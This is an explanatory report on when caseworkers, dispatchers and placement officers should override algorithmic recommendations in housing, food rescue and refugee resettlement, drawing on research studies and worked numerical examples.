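# When staff and volunteers should override algorithmic recommendations in aid and social services

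## How allocation tools work and what can justify an override

Charities, public agencies and humanitarian organisations use software to help decide who gets scarce aid. A housing agency uses it to rank homeless households for the next vacant flat, a resettlement organisation to choose a town for each refugee family, and a food charity to pick which volunteers to tell about a delivery. Most of these services leave the final say to a frontline worker, meaning the caseworker, dispatcher, placement officer or volunteer who decides the individual case or carries out the decision.

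A recommendation is the allocation, match or priority that a tool proposes for a case. An override is a decision by an authorised person that differs from the recommendation on the screen. Researchers often have no record of what the screen showed, so they compare decisions with a rule taken from written policy or reconstructed from past cases. A departure is a decision that differs from such a rule, and the term also covers overrides. Discretion is the freedom an organisation gives a worker to decide a case by judgment.

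Overrides can be judged case by case, by whether the worker has a good reason to reject the recommendation, or across the whole caseload, by whether the worker's overrides leave people better off than the recommendations would have. A worker can give a sensible reason every time and still make the allocation worse on average, because it is easier to find a plausible reason than a correct one.

### Scores, optimisers and schedulers

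A score condenses what an agency has on file about a person into one number, usually a predicted risk or a measure of vulnerability. American homelessness services, for example, have used the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) explains that federal policy came to require services to admit households based on vulnerability scores of this kind. A score ranks people but doesn't allocate help. It leads to a recommendation only when the agency adds a rule, such as "the next flat goes to the highest score". Without such a rule, a worker who sends help to a low scorer isn't overriding a recommendation.

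An optimiser matches many people to many places at once, under limits on capacity. Take three refugee families and two towns, with invented numbers. Hillside has room for one family and Riverside for two. What goes in is an estimate, for each pairing, of the chance that an adult in the family has a job after three months:

| Family | Hillside (1 place) | Riverside (2 places) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% |
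| B | 70% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 30% |

The software maximises the expected number of families with a job. Let v_ij be family i's chance of having a job in town j, and let x_ij be 1 if the family goes there and 0 if it does not. The optimiser picks the x_ij that make Σ v_ij·x_ij as large as possible, subject to one town per family and no more families in a town than it has places. Here there are three ways to fill the places. Sending A to Hillside gives 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.3, sending B gives 1.5, and sending C gives 1.4. The software therefore recommends Hillside for B and Riverside for A and C. Every family would have a better chance in Hillside, but B gets the place because it adds 30 percentage points to B's chances, against 20 for C and 10 for A.

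Suppose the placement officer learns that C's sister lives in Hillside and will look after the children, which raises C's chance of work there to 75%. Sending C to Hillside then yields 1.65 expected jobs, so the override adds 0.15 of a job. If the sister turns out to have moved away, the same override lowers the expected total by 0.1. In both cases family B loses its place, and its chance of work drops from 70% to 40%. When every place in the better town is full, moving one family in means moving another out, usually one that the officer is not talking to. For that reason, it is often better to correct the estimate and run the optimiser again than to move one family by hand.

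A scheduler works with volunteers' time and willingness to help. Its inputs might be a donated load of food, a pickup deadline, and each volunteer's distance and record of accepting trips. The software estimates who would take the trip, then notifies several volunteers or assigns one. Its objective has to balance the chance that someone turns up against the risk that volunteers who get too many messages will stop answering. A dispatcher overrides the scheduler by calling someone it didn't select or by alerting everyone at once.

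### What a formula leaves out

Some information that matters in a case never reaches the software. The intake form may have no box for it, or the client may have lost her job since the interview. Relationships are especially hard to enter as data. For example, a volunteer may have fallen out with the manager of a shelter, or a teenager may talk to only one caseworker. Agencies may also have aims that nobody has managed to express on a single scale. If an agency wants refugees to find work and also wants cousins to live near each other, an optimiser can combine the two aims only after someone has decided how many percentage points of employment to trade for placing cousins close together.

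Rare events are a different problem. *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), by the psychologist Paul Meehl, gives the standard example. A formula puts the chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would keep the 90% estimate, even though the formula was built carefully. Broken legs are so uncommon that there were none in the cases used to build the formula, so it doesn't account for them.

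The broken leg is a narrow example, though people often cite it as a general licence for judgment. The fact is easy to verify, nobody disputes which way it points, and it is strong enough to outweigh everything else in the formula. "She seems really motivated" has none of these properties. Meehl had earlier quoted a much more sweeping view from another psychologist, Gordon Allport, who held that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that this delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. If that were right, every client would be an exception and a worker could override at will. To justify an override on the model of the broken leg, the worker has to name the fact and say why it changes the estimate.

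There is also a principled case for discretion that doesn't depend on prediction. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that software follows rules fixed in advance and cannot adapt to a new or marginal case, while people expect public decisions to respond to their own circumstances. People also expect equal treatment, which tends to decrease as decisions become more responsive to individual circumstances. Green cites earlier scholarship holding that there is no objective way to balance the two.

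The tension is much older than the software. In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1969) used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as teachers, police officers and lower court judges, who deal with citizens all day, have considerable independence and can greatly affect people's lives. They work with too few resources, under threat or challenge, and towards conflicting goals, so they fall back on simplifications and routines. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) argued that these routines and individual decisions in effect become the policy. At best the result is a tolerable way of processing people in bulk, and at worst "favoritism, stereotyping, and routinizing". If Lipsky is right, caseworkers at an agency that drops its formula may well use their own rules of thumb rather than give each client careful attention.

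### Good grounds and bad ones

Four kinds of reason can justify an override.

1. The data are wrong or stale. The file lists two children and there are now three. The best response is to correct the file, after which the recommendation may change without any override at all.

2. The worker has private information, meaning facts about the case that the worker knows and that are missing from the tool's data. The sister in Hillside is an example, and so is the broken leg.

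3. The organisation has an aim that the tool's objective leaves out. An optimiser that maximises employment will separate cousins whenever that adds a fraction of a job. The aim has to belong to the organisation, though. A worker's personal view of what the service ought to be for does not qualify.

4. The recommendation would cross a legal or safety limit. If the law bars a client from a placement, or a route would send a lone volunteer somewhere dangerous, there is nothing to weigh and the worker has to override. When this happens often, the limit belongs in the software as a constraint.

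Inconsistency, prejudice and sympathy also produce overrides, and they can feel much the same to the worker. Inconsistency means that the same facts get different answers on different days or from different workers. A prejudiced worker treats a characteristic such as race as if it were information about the case. Sympathy is the hardest to sort out because the worker has usually learned something true, such as how desperate a mother is. But the worker doesn't know whether the families further down the list are any less desperate, and one of them will lose the place. A useful check is whether the worker would have done the same if the facts had arrived on paper, about a stranger.

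Research on judges who receive algorithmic advice suggests that they override it for both good and bad reasons. The review *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study in which a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. To find out why, the researchers collected further details from the case reports, including homelessness, out-of-state addresses, aggravating circumstances and the view of a pretrial officer. Adding these details to a model improved its predictions of the successful judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the unsuccessful judges' decisions. This is consistent with the successful judges using relevant private information and the others responding to something else, but it isn't conclusive because the added details also included race.

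Other evidence in the review is less favorable to human judgment. In sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would deviate from the advice. Being Black was associated with longer sentences, which *Man and machine* reads as a possible sign of bias. In pretrial detention, judges' discretion widened racial disparities, according to the literature summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). Courts differ from charities, since judges rule on individual defendants rather than manage a waiting list. Still, these findings make it hard to assume that an experienced professional who rejects a recommendation must know something the software lacks.

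### The break-even condition

Whether overrides help on balance depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of wrong ones that the worker corrects, and f the share of right ones that the worker reverses. If every mistake costs the same, overrides help when

p·h > (1 − p)·f

The left side is the share of all cases in which the worker corrects a wrong recommendation, and the right side is the share in which the worker reverses a right one. For example, if 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong and the worker corrects 12 of them, h is 0.6. If the worker also reverses 15 of the 80 that were right, f is about 0.19, and the number of right decisions falls from 80 to 77. The agency would have done better by following the software every time, even though this worker caught most of its errors and left about four in five of its good recommendations alone.

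Put differently, more than half of the overrides that matter have to be right, and here only 12 out of 27 were. (Swapping one wrong choice for another changes nothing in this count.)

The more accurate the tool, the fewer correct recommendations a worker can spoil before overrides do net harm. If only 5 recommendations in 100 are wrong and the worker again catches 60% of them, that makes 3 corrections, so spoiling 4 of the other 95 cases would do more harm than good. With a poor tool that gets 40 wrong, the same worker, with h and f as in the first example, would correct 24 cases and spoil about 11. An override rate of, say, 20% therefore can't be judged high or low without knowing how often the tool is wrong.

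Laboratory evidence suggests that overrides tend to reduce accuracy. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), which *Man and machine* summarises, people who saw algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people who did not, but clearly less accurately than the algorithm, so they would have scored higher by copying it. However, laboratory participants are unlikely to know anything the algorithm doesn't, so the result probably understates what a caseworker who knows the family can add. Workers can also override too rarely, since automation bias (accepting a tool's output when the available information shows it to be wrong) lowers h.

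Mistakes rarely cost the same. Write G for the average gain from a correction and L for the average loss from a reversal, and the condition becomes

p·h·G > (1 − p)·f·L

With 12 corrections and 15 reversals, a worker's overrides do more good than harm if G, the average gain from a correction, is more than 1.25 times L, the average loss from a reversal. If each correction keeps a family out of a dangerous placement, worth 5 units, and each reversal loses a family 1 unit through a longer commute, the overrides gain 60 units and lose 15. If corrections were worth 1 unit and reversals lost 5, the same record would gain 12 units and lose 75. Because G and L are averages over only the cases the worker overrides, someone who steps in only when a great deal is at risk can be wrong more often than right and still do good. A worker who overrides mostly on small matters needs to be right much more often.

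### Need, benefit and the outcome nobody sees

The arithmetic requires knowing which recommendations are wrong, and that depends on what the service is for. Needs-based allocation gives the resource to people who are worst off or at highest risk, while benefit-based allocation gives it to those whose outcomes it would improve most.

Suppose an agency has one place in transitional housing and two eligible households. Household Y has a 20% chance of being stably housed in two years without the place and 30% with it. Household Z has a 40% chance without it and 65% with it. A needs-based rule gives the place to Y, which is worse off, while a benefit-based rule gives it to Z, whose chance would rise by 25 points rather than 10. The expected number of stably housed households is 0.70 if Y gets the place and 0.85 if Z does, but giving it to Z leaves Y with only a 20% chance.

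*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this conflict mathematically. By default, the resource goes to the household with the greater need, but a worker with a limited number of overrides can switch it to the household that would benefit more. If the better-off household would gain more, the gain from switching is the difference between the two households' improvements, which is 15 points in the example. Otherwise, it is zero. In the model, the better-off of two households would gain more half the time, and with N households the needs-based rule picks the one that would gain most only one time in N.

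Those proportions depend on the assumption that a household's potential gain is unrelated to how badly off it is. In a service where the worst off also gain the most, the two rules would mostly lead to the same choices. The model also measures success by total welfare, so a switch from Y to Z always counts as an improvement. An agency that has promised to put need first would consider the switch a breach of that promise. The software made no mistake in recommending Y. A caseworker who chooses Z is pursuing a different aim, which justifies an override only if the agency shares that aim. Many agencies are unclear about which aim they have. Pokharel and colleagues observe that official policy often puts the most vulnerable first, while evaluators judge workers by how many households stay housed. Managers should settle that conflict, because otherwise each caseworker will settle it differently.

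Laboratory work by Green and Chen, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, indicates that showing people a risk assessment can also change how much weight they give to risk relative to other considerations. People's predictions may improve while their decisions move away from the policy's goals.

Even an agency with a settled aim cannot count its good and bad overrides. If the caseworker gives the place to Z, the files will eventually show how Z fared in transitional housing and how Y fared without it, but not how Y would have fared with the place or Z without it. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the decision determines which outcome can be observed. A real agency could not get the 12 corrections and 15 reversals in the example above from its own records.

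Success rates alone are not enough to judge whether overrides help. Suppose 60% of cases go well when workers follow the recommendation and 50% go well when they override it. The overrides may have done harm, but they may equally have helped, if workers overrode in harder cases that would have gone well only 40% of the time under the recommendation. Random assignment can separate these explanations, but few services are willing to allocate beds at random.

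Most researchers therefore estimate the missing outcome. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel and colleagues used machine learning to predict how each household would have fared under the intervention it did not receive. A backtest, which estimates what a tool would have achieved on past cases, depends on the same kind of prediction. Both can use only recorded facts. If a caseworker kept a woman out of a shelter because her violent former partner lives near it, and nobody recorded this, the estimate will treat her as an ordinary case and may count a sound override as an error.

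## Food rescue: dispatchers, volunteers and matching software

Food rescue organisations collect surplus food from shops, caterers and restaurants and take it straight to charities that can use it that day. Many rely on volunteer drivers, including 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, whose staff have worked with several research teams to build software. The teams' studies measure how well the software predicts what volunteers will do, how a matching rule would have performed on past donations, and, in one trial, whether better-targeted notices get more trips covered. None of them measures what happened to the food when a dispatcher rejected a recommendation. The studies therefore show in some detail where dispatchers use their judgment, but give only indirect evidence of how often that judgment is right.

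### From the donor's call to the delivery

A grocery shop might call at one o'clock with forty pounds of bread and salad that must be collected by three. A dispatcher then looks for a charity that wants the food. In *Improving Efficiency of Volunteer-Based Food Rescue Operations*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2020) describe dispatchers phoning one charity after another until one accepted. Distance, the charity's likely willingness and the dispatcher's own experience influenced the order of the calls. The non-profit platform Food Rescue Hero now also gives dispatchers a ranked list of charities.

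Once a charity has accepted, the dispatcher posts the trip on a phone app. Under the settings Shi and colleagues found in use, the app alerted volunteers within five miles of the shop. If nobody had claimed the trip after 15 minutes, it alerted every volunteer available at that time of day. An hour before the pickup deadline, the dispatcher started phoning regulars. The volunteer who claims the trip collects and delivers the food, and can rate the trip and leave a comment.

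| Step | Software | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a charity | Ranks the candidates | Dispatcher picks one and gets its agreement |
| Finding a driver | Sends two rounds of notices | Dispatcher phones regulars if the trip is still open near the deadline |
| Pickup and delivery | Shows the volunteer directions | Dispatcher answers questions |
| Afterwards | Sorts comments by type of problem | Staff decide which donors and charities to contact |

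The dispatcher follows the scheme when she phones a regular volunteer at the prescribed time, and overrides it when she phones at half past one because she knows nobody likes driving to that shop. She can also override the ranked list by sending the bread to a charity lower down.

### Predicting which trips nobody will claim

Shi and colleagues trained a model to warn dispatchers about trips that volunteers would leave unclaimed. Their data covered 4,574 trips from March 2018 to May 2019, of which they counted 749 as unclaimed. Nobody took 672 of these. Very active volunteers claimed the other 77 in the last hour, and the researchers assumed these volunteers did so because a dispatcher had phoned them.

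The system estimates the chance that a volunteer will claim a trip. Its inputs include the trip's length, the weight of the food, the weather, the time of day and the number of active volunteers near each end. A small neural network combines the estimates of six simpler models. The researchers trained the system on trips from 2018 and tested it on those from the first five months of 2019. Its AUC was 0.81, which means it ranks a random claimed trip above a random unclaimed one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

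For a dispatcher, the errors matter more than the AUC. When the model predicted that someone would claim a trip, it was almost never wrong. But it recognised only 64% of the trips that volunteers did claim, and its overall accuracy was 69%. Those figures imply that volunteers claimed about 86 of every 100 test trips. The model would correctly clear 55 of them and flag the other 45, of which only 14 would really go unclaimed. The dispatcher can stop watching the 55, but about two in three warnings are false alarms. (A model that called every trip safe would have been right 86% of the time and would have been useless.)

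The warning is only a score, and the dispatcher will often be right to ignore it, for instance if the usual Tuesday driver always claims late. But ignoring a true warning is a much worse mistake than acting on a false one, because it can waste the food and may lose the donor, while a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary phone call. *Online Policies for Efficient Volunteer Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports that at Food Rescue U.S., a separate organisation that also relies on volunteers, a missed pickup made a donor more than 2.5 times as likely to drop out.

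### When to send notices and when to phone

Local managers interviewed for *Online Policies for Efficient Volunteer Crowdsourcing* worried that too many notices would put volunteers off, and dispatchers' time is short too. Shi and colleagues therefore looked for better settings for three numbers: the delay x before the second round of notices, the radius y of the first round, and the time z before the deadline at which the dispatcher starts phoning. They chose the settings that minimise

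λ·s(x, y, z) + v(y) + q(x, y, z)

Here, s is the share of trips in which the dispatcher has to step in, v and q are the average numbers of notices in the first and second rounds, and λ is the number of notices the organisation would accept to avoid one intervention. The new settings also had to keep the share of trips claimed at least as high as before at every minute of the first two hours.

412 Food Rescue had always used the same settings, so there were no records of what happened under others. To estimate those results, the researchers assumed that a volunteer would take equally long to respond whenever the notice arrived. For example, a volunteer four miles away might have claimed a trip seven minutes after the first notice. With a three-mile radius and a second round of notices after five minutes, he would have heard about the trip five minutes later, so they would estimate that he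 claimed it at minute 12.

The researchers suggested two schemes. They projected that if the dispatcher waited until 45 minutes before the deadline to intervene, with small changes to the notices, interventions would fall by 13% and the number of notices would not rise. Waiting until 32.5 minutes before the deadline would cut interventions by 24%, which they estimated at more than 390 a year, but increase notices by 2%.

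Those savings depend partly on the model's assumption that a dispatcher's call has a 40% chance of success no matter when she makes it. A regular with half an hour left is surely less likely to reach the shop in time than one with an hour. If the dispatcher knows that the nearest regular lives forty minutes away, she should phone before the prescribed 32.5 minutes, because by then it would be too late. Shi and colleagues mention tailoring the settings to each trip as a possible extension, which would remove some of the need for such overrides.

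412 Food Rescue later adopted the recommended actions, which made its operation more efficient, according to *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security*, published in the *INFORMS Journal on Applied Analytics*. The paper also describes a second tool, which picks the volunteers most likely to take each trip and varies its selection so that the same people don't get every notice. In a backtest, the tool raised the hit ratio from 44% to 73%. A hit ratio usually measures how often the person who accepted an offer was among those the system selected. A backtest can't show whether volunteers would have behaved the same way under different notices, so the researchers also ran a randomised trial, in which the tool significantly raised both the claim rate and the hit rate.

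This is stronger evidence than any projection, but the trial compared two automatic ways of sending notices and was not designed to test the dispatcher's phone calls.

### Trips that few volunteers want

A tool that notifies the volunteers most likely to accept a rescue can do well on average but badly in some areas. *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (Tang, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a notification algorithm achieved a completion rate of almost 90% in areas such as downtown but only 40% in some outer suburbs. In the paper's own data, the central region has 720 volunteers nearby, at an average of 7.7 km from the pickup, while the worst-served region, in the north-west, has 85, at an average of 10.6 km.

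Their remedy gives each region its own quota of notices per trip while holding the overall average fixed. As an invented example, suppose 80% of trips start downtown and 20% in the suburbs, and the organisation allows an average of 100 notices per trip. It could send 75 for each downtown trip and 200 for each suburban trip, since 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 200 = 100. The full model also tracks whether each volunteer is currently active, because notices sent today affect who responds tomorrow. Tang and colleagues tested the method on synthetic and historical data, and it beat the standard algorithms.

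Separate quotas may still not help the suburbs. In an example from one of the paper's proofs, the better policy sends no notices in the common, low-value situation and saves them for a rare, valuable one. The same logic could favour downtown if the organisation counts only the total number of trips covered, so managers have to decide how much a suburban delivery is worth. Until they do, a dispatcher who alerts everyone about a suburban trip may be serving an aim that the software's objective leaves out, which is one of the four good grounds for an override. If she does this every week, the organisation should change the quota.

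Organisations can also let a volunteer reserve a recurring trip. The app at Food Rescue U.S. has one button to "claim" a single trip and another to "adopt" it permanently. Adoption means the dispatcher no longer has to find a driver for a regular donation, but *Commitment on Volunteer Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2020) points out that if every volunteer has adopted a trip, nobody is left to collect from a new donor. The paper develops this as a thought experiment and adds suggestive evidence that volunteers' engagement depends on whether they claim trips singly or adopt them. So a dispatcher who persuades her most reliable driver to adopt the Monday bakery run may lose the person she would otherwise phone in an emergency. She sees the benefit immediately, but when a later trip suffers, nobody connects it with her decision.

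VolunteerMatch, a website that lists openings at many charities, also has uneven coverage but no dispatcher to correct it. Levitt (2026), in *Using Data Science to Get Food and Volunteers Where They're Needed Most*, reports that after researchers redesigned the site's matching algorithm, fewer openings went unfilled while the number of sign-ups held steady. If so, the redesign spread volunteers more evenly rather than attracting more of them. Better ranking can evidently do some of the work that a dispatcher does by phone, at least when volunteers are free to choose among many openings.

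### A vote on who gets the food

Choosing which charity receives a donation involves a trade-off between distance and need that better predictions can't settle. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest charity saves volunteers driving but tends to favour neighbourhoods with less need. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) found that at 412 Food Rescue, 20% of recipient charities were getting 70% of the donations. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations, and staff often chose whichever charity was convenient.

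Lee and colleagues asked the people involved to design the rule themselves. Over a year they worked with 23 participants, including donors, volunteers, staff of recipient charities and everyone at 412 Food Rescue who oversaw matching. Each participant compared pairs of imaginary charities that differed in factors such as distance, poverty rate and time since the last donation. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight the person gave to each factor. Participants could also set the weights directly, then choose whichever set of weights represented them better.

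For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the charities, and the software combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With m charities, a model gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second, and so on down to zero. Here is an invented vote among three:

| Model of | Church pantry | After-school club | Shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A pantry manager | 0 | 1 | 2 |
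| A dispatcher | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Only one model ranks the club first, but it comes first overall because no model ranks it last. The dispatcher sees each recommended charity with its score, its average rank among each group of participants, and the features that make it stand out.

That display helps to separate good overrides from bad ones. A dispatcher might prefer a charity round the corner when the top recommendation is twelve miles away. But the models already count distance, and the participants decided how much it should matter. If she chooses the nearer charity only because it is nearer, she replaces their weighting with her own. She would have a better reason to override the recommendation if she knew that the distant charity's fridge had broken that morning.

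In a backtest, the collective rule sent food to needier charities than dispatchers had chosen, without making trips longer. This suggests that dispatchers' choices could be improved, but not that they should always accept the top-ranked charity, since a charity's inability to take the food would not appear in past records. The researchers also had charity staff vote on behalf of the people who eat the food, partly because those people rarely know where it comes from and partly because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them.

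### What the dispatcher knows about today

Lee also helped to identify the factors behind Suggested Nonprofits, the ranked list that dispatchers now use. It first removes charities that are closed or can't take the type of food. It then moves a charity up if it is close to the donor or hasn't received food recently. Food Rescue Hero says the ranking uses only information already in its own database. The ranking leaves out food insecurity by postcode because the available figures don't cover all the places where its partners work. A dispatcher who passes over the top suggestion to reach a poorer neighbourhood may therefore be correcting for a known omission.

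Hannah Ridge, the platform's director of partner success, argues that software can't replace much of what dispatchers know. For example, they may know that a nearby shelter is crowded with people escaping the rain and needs more food than usual, or that a community centre's manager would miss a delivery at 2:30 on Tuesdays because she fetches her daughter from school then. They may also know that one volunteer works from home and will take any last-minute trip in his neighbourhood, or that a house of worship serves many people with particular dietary needs.

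These examples are testimony from an organisation that supplies the software and promotes it as a support for human judgment. They don't measure whether dispatchers who use such knowledge get better results, but they do show that most of it could be recorded. Someone can account for the weekly school run in the centre's opening hours and add the dietary needs to its profile, and software can learn the home worker's habits from the trips he claims. Of the four, only the crowding at the shelter is something a database would probably miss on the day.

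Even there, the dispatcher has to be careful, because rain fills other shelters as well and she may have heard from only one. Food Rescue Hero acknowledges that, on a busy day, food may go to the first charity that answers the phone, which favours charities with staff to spare. The dispatcher's local knowledge comes from the same phone calls, so a charity run by two volunteers may be just as short of food without her knowing.

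Some evidence suggests that the list helps with this. 412 Food Rescue's lead dispatcher, Logan Laizure, says it helps experienced staff spread donations to newer and underserved charities, and Ridge reports that deliveries to the quarter of sites with the fewest have doubled since the launch. But some of those sites will have had an unusually bad spell and would have recovered anyway. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from the list, let alone from dispatchers' decisions to follow or reject it.

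### Reading volunteers' comments

Volunteers often find out first that the information behind a recommendation is wrong. They arrive at a closed pantry, or learn that another driver has already collected the food. 412 Food Rescue receives more than 1,800 comments a year from volunteers, and staff struggled to keep track of them. *RescueLens*, a tool described by Raman, Tang and colleagues (2025), uses the language model GPT-4o mini to sort the comments into seven types of problem. Every month it also ranks donors and charities by how often volunteers have trouble with them, and it drafts corrections to the directions that volunteers see. 412 Food Rescue has used it since May 2025.

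The tool found 96% of the real problems (its recall), and 71% of its flags were real problems (its precision). About 31% of comments in the test sample described a problem. If the same share holds for 1,800 comments a year, about 560 will describe real problems. The tool would find 538 of them and raise 220 false alarms, so the person checking would read 758 comments instead of 1,800. The other 22 problems would be among the more than 1,000 comments that the tool had marked as fine.

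The checker can reject a false alarm after reading a sentence or two, but can correct a miss only by reading comments the tool didn't flag. Raman and colleagues therefore accepted more false alarms to keep misses low. To estimate how many problems it is missing, an organisation has to read a random sample of the unflagged comments from time to time.

The paper's detailed results give 97.4% recall and 83.3% precision for detecting any problem, but these figures are imprecise because the test used only 125 comments. About 39 of those described a problem, so one more miss would lower recall by more than two percentage points. The labels for specific problems are much less reliable than the general warning. When the tool flagged a contact as needing an update, it was right only 28% of the time. Staff should treat a flag as a reason to read the comment and decide for themselves what kind of problem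 it describes.

A correct flag may not need action. The coordinator who contacts donors told the researchers that around half of the reported comments were actionable. The ranking may save more time than the individual flags because a few donors account for many of the problems. For four of the problem types, five donors, or 0.5% of the total, accounted for more than 30% of the comments. Staff can still skip a donor near the top of the list if, for example, they spoke to the shop last week and it has changed its pickup time. The score is based on past trips, so it would take a while to reflect the change.

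### When an algorithm replaced the managers

Testing whether people assign work better than software requires choosing at random which of them assigns it. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes an experiment that did this at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, with 95 legal analysts and 1,405 cases against companies. Managers assigned cases to 39 of the analysts, and an algorithm assigned them to the other 56. All the analysts were supposed to finish their cases by the end of 2023.

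Analysts finished 37.8% of the algorithm's cases on time, compared with 44.1% of the managers' cases, although the agency had expected the algorithm to speed things up. After adjusting for differences among analysts and cases, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points. (They give the control group's rate as 40%, but that is the average for both groups.) The estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 2.6 points. It is significant only at the 10% level, and a test that repeatedly reshuffled the analysts between groups gave a p-value of about 0.07. Without the adjustments, the estimated reduction is 4.3 points and isn't statistically significant.

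The most likely explanation is that managers knew their staff. When managers assigned cases, experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than others to receive a complex one, but when the algorithm assigned them, the difference was only 3 points. In one analysis, nearly all of the lost productivity came from complex cases. A similar analysis in the appendix has a result in the same direction, but it isn't statistically significant. Fines and appeals showed no clear difference, so there is no sign that the faster work under managers was sloppier.

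The managers were compared with a weak algorithm, though. It shuffled the cases at random within each economic sector and divided them about equally among the analysts. It repeated this 100 times, worked out a schedule for each version and kept the one with the most cases expected to be completed by the end of the year. It did not match hard cases to experienced analysts, although the agency had data on experience. A better algorithm might have closed much of the gap. The managers may also have done better than usual because the experiment left them with fewer analysts to think about.

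The Peruvian study comes closer to testing a dispatcher against software than any study of 412 Food Rescue, because the agency randomised whether managers or an algorithm made the assignments and drew both groups' cases from the same pool. But the managers and the algorithm worked separately, so nobody could look at the algorithm's list and change the two or three assignments that seemed wrong. Ferreira and Cermeño León note that combining the two might produce different results.

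The finding applies best to the calls a dispatcher makes near a deadline, when she is choosing a person for a task and may know who can lift heavy crates or who gets on with the shop's manager. It applies less well to ordinary notices, because volunteers can ignore trips that don't suit them, while the Peruvian analysts had to take the cases on their lists. Much of the matching therefore happens without anyone having to know a volunteer's circumstances. 412 Food Rescue's newer tool also selects the volunteers most likely to take each trip, whereas the Peruvian algorithm made no such selection among analysts. The experiment is even less relevant to choosing a charity, where the dispatcher's knowledge is about who needs the food rather than who can do the job.

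## Refugee placement: recommendations that staff can adjust

Before a refugee family with no relatives in the United States arrives, a resettlement agency chooses a town for them. Two agencies have used software that recommends a town and lets staff choose another, so staff changes are overrides in the strict sense. But most of the published evidence comes from backtests that assume staff accept every recommendation. A randomised trial in Switzerland tested the recommendations, but not the decisions to reject them.

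### How Annie MOORE places a family

Nine American agencies meet every week or two to divide up the refugees whom the government has cleared for arrival. In May 2018, one of them, HIAS (originally the Hebrew Immigrant Aid Society), began using a program called Annie MOORE to help place families among its affiliates, the roughly 20 local offices that receive them. *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* (Trapp, Teytelboym and colleagues, 2018) explains how the program works. Agencies almost always send refugees who have relatives in the country to live near those relatives. The program is for the remaining third or so, who can go to any affiliate with room and the right services.

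It first predicts each refugee's chance of having a job 90 days after arrival, at each affiliate, from facts such as age, education, English and medical conditions. Adding up the chances of a family's members gives v_ij, the number of people in family i who can expect to have a job at affiliate j. As in the Hillside example, the software then chooses the x_ij that maximise

Σ v_ij·x_ij

within these limits:

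- Σ_j x_ij ≤ 1, so no family goes to more than one affiliate.
- m_jk ≤ Σ_i s_ik·x_ij ≤ c_jk, where s_ik is how much of service k family i needs. The service may be places, school seats or English classes, and each affiliate has a maximum c_jk and sometimes a minimum m_jk.
- x_ij ≤ a_ij, where a_ij is 0 if the affiliate lacks something essential for the family, such as support in its language or for single parents.

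Capacity counts people, so a large family can displace more than one small one. In this invented week, two affiliates have five places each:

| Family | People | Expected jobs in Fairview | Expected jobs in Milton |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| B | 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

There are two ways to house everyone. If A alone goes to Fairview, the expected number of jobs is 1.1 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.2. If B and C go there instead, it is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4, so the software recommends that. Family A would gain more from Fairview than either of the others (0.4 of a job, against 0.3 each), but moving it in pushes both of them out, and together they lose 0.6. To justify the move on employment grounds, a placement officer needs information that raises A's expected jobs in Fairview by more than 0.2, such as a firm offer of work for the father. She also has to check whether B or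 C has an equally good reason to be there.

Each family appears on the screen as a tile that staff can drag from one affiliate to another. The expected total changes with each move, and an exclamation mark appears if the new affiliate lacks something the family needs. Staff can also lock a family in place and have the software rematch everyone else. Suppose C speaks only Tigrinya and Milton has no interpreter. If the officer locks A into Fairview and reruns the match, B goes to Milton, C has no place, and the total drops to 1.7. She would then have to find a place for C by hand, and might well unlock A.

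Staff should defer less to the employment scores at small affiliates. Only seven of the 20 affiliates had received at least 200 refugees, so the first version of the model pooled the other 13 and gave a family the same predicted chance of work at all of them. If an officer knows that one of the 13 is next to a factory that is hiring, the score can't reflect that. If there is room, the officer can move a family between two of these affiliates without lowering predicted employment.

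### What the backtest measured

Trapp and colleagues tested the method on 329 families who arrived in the 2017 fiscal year, before HIAS had the software. The families included 498 people of working age, of whom 159 had found work after 90 days. The model predicted 158 jobs for their actual placements and between 22% and 38% more for the placements it would have recommended.

The gain varied with the limits the researchers imposed. It was 38% when affiliates could exceed their capacity by up to 10% and the software ignored language and other support needs. It fell to 22% when the software had to meet those needs and keep the average family size at each affiliate to at least 2.5 people. Without a family-size rule, the software sent many single people to three affiliates with good job prospects and larger families to the rest, which an agency might consider unfair.

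Both figures probably overstate what an agency would gain. When the researchers used a different but about equally accurate prediction model, the gains in the same two scenarios were 25% and 10%. They had also placed the whole year's arrivals at once, which no agency can do. In a scenario where placing everyone at once gave a 32% gain, placing them monthly gave 28%, and weekly only 16%.

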